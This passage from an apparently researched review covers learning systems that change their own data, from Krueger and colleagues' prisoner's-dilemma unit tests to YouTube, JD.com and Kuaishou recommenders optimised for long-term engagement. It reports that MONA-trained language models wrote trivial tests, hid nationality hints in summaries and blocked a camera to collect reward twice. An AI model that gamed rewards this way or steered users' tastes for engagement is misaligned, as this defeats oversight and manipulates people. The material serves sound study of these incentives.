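|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 onto 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 2 |
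| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 2 |

Defection spreads to one other agent while the gains from past cooperation last, but by step 7 all the agents are cooperating again. The same rule would eliminate a lone cooperator among defectors, because the cooperator earns −1 on its first step. But the agents start with random tendencies, so a large population will normally include some cooperators.

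The experiments support this fairly well. Without an outer loop, learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, they often failed both when the population was large and the interval short. The prisoner's dilemma runs used 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues also tried REINFORCE as the outer loop, with the total reward over the last T steps as its objective. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. Selection over a longer period is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even without population-based training.

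### A myopic Q-learner that keeps cooperating

Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop to isolate the correlation, and trained agents by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so each agent's Q-value for an action was the average reward it had received for that action. The agent chose the action with the higher average, except that one time in ten it picked at random.

If cooperation and defection were equally likely at the previous step, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent's consecutive actions are usually the same. A cooperating agent occasionally defects at random and receives 1/2, which raises its estimate for defection. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the agent starts defecting regularly. The first defection gives a reward of 1/2 and every later one gives −1/2, so the estimate soon falls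 below that for cooperation, which has barely changed because the agent has hardly been cooperating. The agent then goes back to cooperating. The two estimates remain close together, and the agent spends most of its time cooperating, even though defecting always gives a higher reward at the present step.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues first describe, agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Of the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed in this way. In the failed runs, both Q-values hovered around −0.07. In the others, they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the calculated values of −0.45 and −0.95 for an agent that cooperates only when a random choice makes it do so. Agents also kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000.

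The failures required a special start, however. The researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected after a defection, with a reward of −1/2, and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that this failure is common. It also shows that passing the test is limited evidence of safety, since anyone who had tested Q-learning only from the normal start would have judged it safe.

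Economists have found a similar effect in pricing algorithms, where the opponent is another learner. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners with no memory of past moves. Each starts with two dollars and can put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always earns 2 − g more than investing it. When g was large, the learners still cooperated most of the time, with occasional spells of defection, for much the same reason as the agent that plays its past self. Each learner seldom tries the action it isn't using, so its estimate for that action goes out of date, and the two learners' errors are correlated. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates the estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated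 Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves a related result and finds collusion in deep Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network.

Such cooperation may not last. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for two such learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is stable in the long run if they keep exploring. Reaching it can take an extremely long time, especially when the discount factor is high. In their simulations of the pool game, reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer when g was at most 1.6. Myopia therefore makes cooperation less likely in these games but doesn't rule it out. It is unclear whether the long-run result extends to the unit test, because the result depends on the two learners' estimates drifting apart, and an agent playing against its past self has only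 one set of estimates.

### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a reader, favouring types that are more loyal to the service. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article according to their type's interests. The reader's type then changes in two ways:

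- Its loyalty rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, at a rate of 0.03. This changes who uses the service (covariate shift).
- Its interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003, whatever the reader clicked on, and the simulation rescales all of the type's interests to keep their overall size constant. This changes what readers click on (concept shift).

The first rule represents people's tendency to stay where they find what they like, and the second their tendency to believe what they have seen before. Both rules produce shift under any recommender, so the experiment can only test whether a change of training method produces more of it. Twenty recommenders each had their own copy of the service, all starting with the same readers. In 20 trials, an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every 10 steps, without altering any settings.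 Another 20 matching trials ran without this selection.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate and faster to improve. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience. Because a more accurate recommender might shift its readers more even without selection, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The overall pattern held for other settings as long as the types of reader were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

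This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the immediate reward, so persistent cooperation is a clear sign that something other than the present reward is influencing the agent. In the news service, showing people what they like both improves present accuracy and contributes to later shift. Copying might also cause extra shift by itself. A recommender copied from a service whose readers have already changed keeps predictions fitted to those readers, and may push its new readers the same way. Copying recommenders at random would have tested this, but the experiment used recommenders that were never copied as the comparison. The published equations also probably omit a scaling factor, because with ten types of article and interests rescaled to a length of 1, no article could attract more than about 24% of clicks, which would make 60% accuracy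 impossible.

Other researchers later reused this simulation to test objectives that remove the incentive directly.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the selection interval T, the outer loop scores the learners before any of them returns to an earlier copy. A learner that cooperates therefore raises the score of the rival that follows it, which lowers the chance that the outer loop will copy the cooperator.

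In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked for Q-learning, where no agent ended up cooperating most of the time. It removed the misleading correlation between an agent's present action and what had happened one step earlier in its current environment.

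Swapping failed in the news service. It had no noticeable effect on the speed or size of the shift under population-based training, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. The method relies on the copies staying similar, but each copy's readers change in response to what they see, so a recommender that has adapted to one group is soon serving another with different interests. These readers also change whatever the recommender's incentives are.

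A real service would face the same difficulty. It would also need groups of users who don't influence one another, a condition that fails when people talk to their friends or read the same newspapers.

### Beyond the toy environments

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that the inner loop hides, but not how often this happens in larger systems. The learners in these tests have one or two adjustable numbers and can change their data with a single, simple action. A real recommender would have to discover which of many thousands of items make its users more predictable.

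Language models provide some evidence that the choice of algorithm still matters at a larger scale. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The model earned one reward for correct test cases, even if they were too easy, and another for code that passed them. Two training methods used these same rewards and differed only in their horizon. When training credited the test cases with the reward for the code, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, thorough ones. When training judged each step only by its own reward, the model's measured score was lower but its code was better.

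In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but the myopic method did not. The hints returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model complete the decision and used the outcome to score the summary. Optimisation was still myopic, but the summary's score now contained information about the later decision, so later consequences affected learning, as they had with the myopic agents under population-based training.

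*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) re-examines a third experiment from that work, in which an agent in a grid world can block a camera to collect a reward twice. Using the published data, it confirms that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under the myopic method. The myopic agent depends on an overseer's judgement of which actions will be useful later. When a learned model supplied this judgement, the best version of the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with an ideal overseer.

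Population-based training is still in use. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on eight language models that can inherit one another's weights during training, and finds that this inheritance improves results. It scores the models on validation tasks that don't change in response to them, so there is no incentive to shift the data. There would be one if the score came from live users whose later behaviour depended on a model's earlier answers.

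Companies also select among finished models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an evolutionary process, in which developers copy, modify or abandon whole models according to the models' success in deployment. This selection is an outer loop, even if nobody designed it as one. It acts on far fewer candidates, and far less often, than the outer loops in the runs that failed the unit tests, so a similar failure is less likely. But a long A/B test of engagement adds up rewards over many steps, and in the prisoner's dilemma, an outer loop that summed rewards this way was enough to make myopic agents cooperate.

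## Recommenders trained for long-term engagement

Several large companies have deliberately given their recommenders a longer horizon, which arose by accident during training in the laboratory tests. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at YouTube, the online retailer JD.com and the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou described recommenders trained on rewards that arrive hours or days after a recommendation. The companies hoped to increase viewing and return visits. Whether their systems could also have learned to change users depends on how far ahead the rewards reached and how the systems represented each person. The comparisons made in the live tests determine whether anyone would have noticed.

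### YouTube's policy-gradient recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a recommender that helped to fill YouTube's homepage and the panel beside each video. It was one of many *candidate generators*, each of which nominates a small set of videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate model then ranks the nominations. In the language of reinforcement learning:

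- The state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the user's history and updates after each video the user responds to. Videos the user ignored don't affect it.
- An action is the choice of a video.
- The reward reflects what the user did with the video, and is zero if the user didn't click on it.
- The horizon is 4 to 10 hours.

The training method is REINFORCE, which Krueger and colleagues also used for their agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Those agents credited an action only with the reward from the same step, whereas YouTube's recommender credits a video with everything that happens over the next several hours:

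- change in parameters = step size × R × ∇ log π(video | state)

Here π(video | state) is the probability that the policy picks the video, ∇ log π is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and R is the discounted sum of the later rewards. These methods are called *policy gradients* because they adjust the policy directly, without first estimating Q-values. If someone watches a four-minute cooking video and then fifty minutes of other things, the cooking video gets credit for most of those fifty minutes, whether or not it led to them. Training has to average over many users to separate real effects from coincidences.

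### Learning from other systems' records

The formula is correct only if the policy in training also chose the videos in the data. This is easy to arrange with a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally been able to generate millions of trials from the policy they are studying with almost no effort. YouTube would have had to try out each version of its policy on real viewers. Its data came instead from earlier versions and from other recommenders that worked quite differently.

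Chen and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with ten imaginary items whose rewards run from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old system shows the worst items most often, with item 1 appearing ten times in 55 and item 10 only once. If training doesn't correct for this skew, each item's share under the new policy becomes proportional to its reward times its old share. The best and worst items then each get 10/220, or 4.5%. The new policy's average reward is 5.5, no better than choosing at random.

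The remedy, *off-policy correction*, multiplies each record by an *importance weight*, π/β, where π and β are the probabilities that the new policy and the old systems, respectively, would choose that video for that user. A video that the old systems showed once in 1,000 times and the new policy would show once in 50 gets a weight of 20. With these weights, the learner in the example settles on item 10 regardless of what the old system preferred. YouTube had no record of β, partly because Chen and colleagues didn't control all the recommenders involved, so a second output of the same network estimates it from the logged choices.

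A few records with very large weights can dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore cap the weight at e³ (about 20). When they raised the cap to e⁵ (about 148) in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%.

They also simplify the weight, which affects what the system can learn about the long run. R includes the rewards from later recommendations, so an exact weight would also have to include the ratios for all of those, multiplied together. If the new policy were twice as likely to make each of ten later choices, those ratios alone would multiply the weight by 1,024. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the present video, so the learner estimates what a video leads to if the *old* systems choose everything afterwards. In the earlier example of items A and B, such a learner could still discover that B is worth recommending, because the old systems mostly show A. It would be slow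 to find a plan whose steps increase reward only in combination, since the old systems would seldom have carried out the rest of the plan. But each new version adds its own choices to the records, so a policy might gradually learn such a plan over many rounds of retraining.

### Recommending several videos at once

With the importance weight alone, the policy tends to put nearly all its probability on the single best video, which is a poor way to fill a page. The *top-K correction* deals with this. Suppose that the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates. A video with probability π then appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on this probability instead of π multiplies each update by

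- K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

For K = 16, the multiplier is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.001, 3.3 at 0.1 and 0.0005 at 0.5. Training therefore quickly raises the probability of a promising but rare video, and stops once the video is almost certain to appear, which leaves room for others. Suppose there are two slots and ten items, with one item worth 10, one worth 9 and the other eight worth 1 each. The corrected objective is highest when the best item has a probability of 10/19 and the second best 9/19, whereas the uncorrected objective would give the best item a probability of 1.

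The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video per page and that a video's long-run value doesn't depend on the other videos on the page.

### What YouTube's live tests compared

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method one after another on live traffic.

| Change | Control | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from partly random recommendations | No random recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
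| Importance weight | No correction for old choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | Importance weight only | +0.85% | −0.16% |

After each successful experiment, the improved system became the control for the next one and supplied its data. Chen and colleagues warn that later versions therefore can't be compared with the original system. Adding up the percentages would be a mistake for the same reason. On a service as large as YouTube, 0.85% is a lot of viewing, but it is a small change in any one person's behaviour.

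Both sides of every test used the same reward function, so none of these experiments measured what YouTube gained by counting 4 to 10 hours of rewards instead of one click. The gains came from learning better from old data and filling pages better.

The horizon limits what the system could have learned to do to people. It is long enough for the system to find videos that start an evening of viewing, but if a video changed someone's politics and this led to more clicks a month later, R would not include those clicks. The state doesn't help to identify such changes either, because it changes both when the system learns something about a user and when the user develops a new interest, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two.

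The tests lasted days, so most of the measured effect was probably an immediate response to different recommendations. The tests can't confirm this, because watch time rises whether people find better videos or become more inclined to watch. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra videos viewed under the importance weight as a sign of enjoyment, but they also count the top-K correction as an improvement, even though viewers watched slightly fewer videos, but for longer. The importance weight also nearly tripled the share of YouTube's nominations from outside the most popular videos. This happened because the new model no longer favoured videos just for having been recommended often by the old one.

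### SlateQ and the value of a list

A second YouTube project tested the longer horizon more directly. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, estimate Q-values, which would normally require a separate value for every possible page, or *slate*, of videos. Even ten candidates and three places give 120 slates, and the real system had hundreds of candidates. Their method, SlateQ, avoids this with two assumptions:

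- The user picks one item from the slate, or none.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked.

The value of a slate is then an average of the values of its items:

- Q(state, slate) = sum over items of P(user picks the item) × Q(state, item)

Here Q(state, item) is the long-run value of the user consuming the item. The system can learn it from records of single videos, and most services already have a click-prediction model that can supply the probabilities.

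Ie and colleagues give an example in which the best slate leaves out the most attractive video. Users choose each option with probability proportional to its appeal. Video *a* has an appeal of 2 and a long-run value of 0.8. Videos *b₁* and *b₂* each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, and choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. A slate with *a* and *b₁* has an expected value of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65. A slate with *b₁* and *b₂* has an expected value of about 0.67, because *a* no longer draws users away from them. A recommender that considered only immediate reward would have no reason to leave out *a* unless its immediate reward were also lower.

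The second assumption also means that a thumbnail or headline the user sees but doesn't click has no effect on them in the model, so the learner can't learn to influence users through such items. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that unclicked items may arouse curiosity and treat the assumption as a simplification.

In their simulation, by contrast, each item a user consumes shifts the user's interest in its topic, usually in the direction it already leans. There are 20 topics, 14 of low average quality and 6 of high quality. Each session has a limited time budget, and good items use up less of it, so a user who comes to like the better topics stays longer. Ie and colleagues made the users' interests fully visible to the learner in order to study "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests", an aim that few papers by a platform's own researchers describe so openly.

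The best long-horizon method averaged 174.6 in engagement per session, compared with 166.3 for the myopic method and 159.2 for random slates. The average quality of what people consumed also rose, from −0.54 under the myopic method to −0.31. Some of this improvement could have come from choosing better items for people's existing interests, so it doesn't prove that the learner steered those interests. The researchers also chose to make quality prolong sessions. If they had made topics that people regret watching do the same, the algorithm would have recommended those just as effectively.

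On YouTube's homepage, Ie and colleagues replaced the ranking model's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-run engagement. They kept the production network's structure and inputs, which makes this a much cleaner test of lengthening the horizon than the earlier experiments. The method discounts a reward that arrives after time t by multiplying it by γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale. They don't disclose how many days of rewards it counts.

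In a three-week test on a small share of users, the longer horizon significantly raised engagement per session compared with a control group. The measure was again time spent, so it could not distinguish users who had found better videos from those who had formed a stronger habit. Like Chen and colleagues' method, the live version estimated an item's value by assuming that the existing policy would choose what came next, so each round could improve on that policy by only one step.

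### Rewarding the return visit

Watch time has an obvious weakness as a measure of satisfaction, since people can spend an hour on something and wish they hadn't. A return visit seems better, because the user decides to come back after time away from the service. It also requires a longer horizon. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, present an early system of this kind, FeedRec, for a shopping feed at JD.com. Its reward at each step is

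- clicks + 0.005 × items browsed + 0.005 × β/(days until the next visit)

where β is a constant (unrelated to the β of off-policy correction). Returning after one day earns five times as much on the last term as returning after five. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

FeedRec explicitly models user behavior. One network simulates what users click, how long they spend on an item, whether they leave and when they return. Another network estimates Q-values and trains partly on these simulated users. Among the systems with a published reward for return visits, FeedRec comes closest to having the explicit model that a recommender would need to plan its effects on people.

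Zou and colleagues tested FeedRec on simulated users who stayed longer and returned sooner when recommendations were more varied or, in a second version, moderately varied. FeedRec found the best degree of variety in both versions, although variety was not part of its objective. On the JD.com data it also favoured more varied recommendations. This is a harmless way to raise retention, as far as an outsider can tell, but the system would have adopted any other pattern that brought its simulated users back.

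Zou and colleagues tested FeedRec on 17 days of past records from about 472,000 users, not on live shoppers. They trained it on the first 15 days and estimated its results on the last two by reweighting the old system's records. The estimated gains are very large, with 4.03 clicks per session against 2.56 for the best competing method, and 3.9 days between visits against 5.7. These estimates are hard to take literally because one competing method has an estimated return time of 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the data was 17. The figures therefore can't be ordinary averages of the observed gaps. By comparison, every change that Chen and colleagues measured in their live tests at YouTube was below 1%.

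Kuaishou did put retention into service. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, define a session as the period from opening the app to leaving it, and train a system called RLUR to minimise the total time that users stay away:

- T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the present session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Within a session there is no discounting, because a user makes many requests for videos and the reward for returning would otherwise fade away before it reached the early ones. Between sessions, γ is 0.95. A gap fourteen sessions further on therefore counts about half as much as the present one. That is less than five days away for someone who opens the app three times a day, and two weeks for someone who opens it once.

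RLUR chooses videos indirectly, by weighting the predictions of eight existing models. These models predict how a user will respond to each video, for instance by watching it to the end, commenting or following its creator. RLUR gives each prediction a weight between 0 and 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. RLUR can thus learn that videos people comment on bring a certain kind of user back sooner. It can promote a particular opinion only to the extent that this opinion attracts more comments than another.

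Return times are also very noisy, since holidays and news events affect them more than any recommendation does. Cai and colleagues divide each return time by its predicted value and train separate policies for very active and less active users. They also keep watch time and interactions in the objective, with the same weight as return time, and add a bonus for trying unfamiliar situations. Because the objective mixes short-term and long-term rewards, one can't attribute its effects to the retention reward alone.

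In a simulator based on Kuaishou's records, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 in a simple version of the method reduced the average time to return from 2.001 days to 1.961. The live test randomly divided users between RLUR and an older method that searches for good weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention was 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues count differences in retention above 0.01% as statistically significant on such a service.

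The difference grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues plausibly attribute the growth to continued training, but a gradual change in users' habits would also make the difference grow. Comparing two groups that are still using different recommenders can't separate these explanations.

Some of the same Kuaishou researchers went a step further in a method that rewards a change in the user by design. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, show pairs of user histories to a "teacher", either a person or a program with fixed criteria, who marks the better one. A history in which someone becomes more active beats one in which activity declines. A reward model learns to give each step a score r such that

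- P(history 1 is better) = e^(sum of r in history 1) / (e^(sum of r in history 1) + e^(sum of r in history 2))

and the recommender then trains on these scores. Although Xue and colleagues speak of learning from human preferences, these are a teacher's preferences about how users should develop, and the users themselves have no say in them. More activity may well be a sign that people like the service, as they assume. A user who was trying to cut down would count as a failure.

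### Measuring what users have learned

Google's search-advertising group had already found a way to separate the effects of changing a service from the effects of changes in its users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines *ads blindness*, a decline in people's tendency to click on advertisements after poor experiences with them, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*. An ordinary A/B test of a page with more advertisements mixes two effects. The extra advertisements attract clicks at once, and over the following months people may learn to ignore them. The learned effect is often much smaller than day-to-day changes in the immediate one.

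Their solution is to add a *post-period*, in which both groups receive the same pages again after a treatment of about three months. If the groups were alike before the treatment, any remaining difference must come from what they experienced during it. To check that they were alike, the same comparison is also made before the treatment starts.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore also show the new version each day to a different random sample of people who normally see the old one. Suppose that on a certain day these newcomers click on 5% of the advertisements, while people who have had the new version for three months click on 4.5%. Both groups are looking at the same kind of page, so the difference of one tenth is due to learning. (Google identified people by browser cookies, which makes the groups somewhat unreliable over long periods,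 but the researchers ran several other checks.)

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click changed gradually and then settled at a new level, much as in Dean and colleagues' example of the bored viewer. They report that the change was driven by the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, measured by the advertisements' relevance and the pages they led to. The findings allowed Google to predict long-term effects from short experiments and to include them when judging new versions.

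The company acted on the results. In 2011 it changed the auction that ranks advertisements so that users' satisfaction after a click counted for more. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of advertisements on its search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this benefited both users and the business. They are Google employees describing Google's decisions, and the business figures aren't public, but the company had little reason to cut so many advertisements unless it believed that doing so would help the business.

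Here a longer horizon clearly restrained Google, because what users learned reduced its income. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, Google still had an incentive to influence its users by making them more willing to click, and it tried to do this by showing them better advertisements. Estimating long-term effects in the same way would not protect people from a change that increased engagement, such as a habit of checking an app late at night. The long-term estimate would then be higher than the short-term one, and the company would have a reason to encourage the change further.

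The post-period would still reveal such a change. If Kuaishou had given both groups the same recommender after day 100, a lasting difference in visits would have suggested that the users had changed, while an immediate return to equality would have suggested that the earlier difference came from a better service. This test would measure only behaviour, and other kinds of field experiment are needed to find out whether people's opinions or tastes have changed.

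### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, but not necessarily to optimise over a longer horizon. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Russian internet company VK, write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that recommenders typically still optimise immediate signals such as clicks. They discuss two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, that train by reinforcement learning on their own recommendations. In both, a ranking model supplies the reward, so the recommender learns to propose items that the ranking model scores highly. If the scores predict the user's response to the present item, the recommender is myopic even though it is trained by reinforcement learning. A related system, OneRec-Think, uses reinforcement learning mostly to direct a language model's reasoning towards predicting the user's next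 interaction.

Matveev and colleagues are promoting a long-horizon alternative, so they have some interest in stressing that others lack one. But their description agrees with De Pasquale and colleagues' view, also from 2026, that reinforcement learning for recommenders remains largely experimental. Neither account shows whether YouTube or Kuaishou still runs the systems described above.

Their own system recommends music. A track earns a reward of 1 if the listener likes it, plus up to 0.1 for the share of it they listen to. The discount factor is 0.9 per track, so a like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The method keeps the importance ratios for several later choices, whereas YouTube's method kept only one ratio. On a large public set of listening records, keeping several ratios gave a higher estimated reward per session than keeping one, and the system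 did better than models trained to predict the next track.

A second model predicts how a listener will respond to each track, given everything played so far. When choosing a recommendation, the system can use this model to simulate what would follow each candidate and then pick the one with the highest predicted total. More simulation led to higher totals, but these totals came from the model's own predictions, not from listeners. The system plans over a single run of recommended tracks, which is enough to put someone in the mood for a certain kind of song but probably not to change their taste in music. The simulation can be set to run further ahead, but the result then depends more on how accurately the model predicts changes in people.

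## Adapting to tastes that shift

A recommender that plans several songs ahead needs a rule for how the listener will change. VK's music system learned its rule from listening records. Other researchers write the rule as an equation so they can calculate what a planner gains over a myopic learner. Their equations describe people who tire of a song, grow to like what they are shown, become exhausted or leave. These are assumptions about psychology, and only experiments on real users can show whether tastes change in these ways.

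### Tiring of a favourite

People usually enjoy a song less when they hear it repeatedly, and enjoy it more again after a rest. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, add this to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner chooses again and again among options with unknown rewards. Each item has a satiation level that starts at 0:

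- next satiation = r × (satiation + 1) if the service has just played the item, and r × satiation if it hasn't
- enjoyment = base value − k × satiation

Here r, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts until the next step, and k is how much satiation spoils the item. (The full model also includes random noise.)

Suppose a listener's favourite song has a base value of 2 and another song has a base value of 1, with r = 0.5 and k = 1 for both. The first play of the favourite is worth 2. Its satiation is then 0.5, so a second play is worth 1.5. Satiation rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and a third play is worth 1.25. The value keeps falling towards 1 but never reaches it, so a myopic learner never switches songs, even if it tracks satiation perfectly.

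| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite every time (myopic) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 6.94 |
| Alternate the two songs | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 7.19 |
| Favourite twice, then the other once | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 7.44 |

In the long run, the three plans average 1, 1.17 and 1.24 per step.

Planning can help only if the items differ. Leqi and colleagues prove that the myopic policy is optimal when all items have the same base value, the same r and the same k. A rested song is then always worth more than one the service has just played, so the myopic learner cycles through the songs without any planning.

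Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Leqi and colleagues therefore plan w steps at a time. With the values in the example, they bound the resulting loss at about 2/w per step. In a simulation with five items and 30 steps, the exact plan took 1,610 seconds to compute. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took under two seconds and achieved nearly as much reward.

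The planner needs the base value, r and k for every item. To estimate them, the algorithm plays each item many times in a row and records how far enjoyment has fallen since the first play. For the favourite song, the falls are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each after the first is half the previous one plus 0.5, which gives r = 0.5 and k = 1. The listener has to sit through this repetition for roughly T^(2/3) of T steps, or 100 of the first 1,000 songs.

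The equation may also be wrong. It treats items as independent, although someone who is sick of one pizzeria probably won't want to go to another. People also come to like some songs more as they hear them. The published algorithm uses the absolute value of its estimate of k, so it would treat such a song like one that the listener tires of at the same rate, and hold it back when it should play it more. Leqi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users whose tastes follow the equation, so we don't know how much these mistakes would worsen its recommendations.

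### Drifting towards what is shown

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study the opposite effect, in which people warm to what they already like. They represent the user and each item as arrows of length 1, whose directions stand for mixtures of attributes such as genres. The user's *affinity* for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the user dislikes the item. After each recommendation,

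- new user arrow = user arrow + η × affinity × item arrow, rescaled to length 1

People thus move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and η sets how far they move.

If the service keeps showing one item that the user likes, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the user and the item by 1 + η. Suppose the user starts 60° from the item, with an affinity of 0.5, and η is 0.5. Over three showings, the angle shrinks to 49°, 38° and then 27°, while the affinity rises to 0.65, 0.79 and then 0.89. With further showings, the angle approaches zero.

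This makes high affinity very easy to achieve. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 is only about 1.26, no matter how long the service runs. The service only needs to know whether the user likes the item at all. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics favor policies that change users while learning very little about them.

A myopic learner that always picks the item closest to a user's current tastes has the same effect, even though it has no incentive to change people. Each user's tastes converge on the nearest item, so people whose tastes once varied around that item end up alike. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. In related models where everyone sees the same content, the population instead polarises, splitting between two opposite poles.

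To hold tastes steady, the service can reward closeness to the user's *starting* taste. Always showing the nearest item does badly by this measure because the user drifts to it. A varied sequence can do much better. Suppose two items lie 30° either side of the user. Showing one moves the user 9° towards it, and then showing the other brings the user back to about 2° on the far side of the start. If the items lie 20° away on one side and 40° on the other, the pulls balance on average if the service shows the nearer item about 61% of the time.

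The items also have to be close enough to the user's starting taste. If they lie 60° either side of it and the service shows them equally often, any slight lean towards one tends to grow until the user likes that item and dislikes the other. More generally, multiplying each item's arrow by its own transpose and averaging the results over the mix gives a matrix. The user's taste settles on the direction that this matrix stretches most, so the service needs a mix that makes this direction match the starting taste.

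Dean and Morgenstern prove that when such a mix exists, the total departure from the user's starting taste grows, with high probability, only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, whereas it grows in proportion to that number with a single fixed item. The proof requires people to become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If this sensitivity, η, stays constant, the user's taste keeps fluctuating around its starting point.

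The service must know the user's starting taste, but every recommendation that reveals this taste also changes it. Dean and Morgenstern show that noiseless ratings can identify the starting taste, at least locally, if the items shown cover every dimension. They leave noisy ratings to later work. An error in the estimate worsens the result at every step, because the service then holds the user's taste at the wrong point. Even with a perfect estimate, the policy would counteract changes that people were making for their own reasons, which is why Krueger and colleagues didn't want systems to have an incentive to preserve preferences. The service would also need to know which equation applies to each user, since repetition lowers enjoyment in the satiation model and raises it in this one.

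### When to suggest a break

Many platforms let users set reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when the service itself should suggest one. In their model, each user has a visit rate and a level of interest between 0 and 1:

- new interest = interest × (1 + c × (1 − interest) − d × visit rate)
- new visit rate = visit rate × (1 − a + b × new interest)

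In this model, visits use up interest, and interest brings people back. The equations are of the kind ecologists use for predators and their prey. A break sets both effects to zero for one step, so the visit rate falls and interest recovers.

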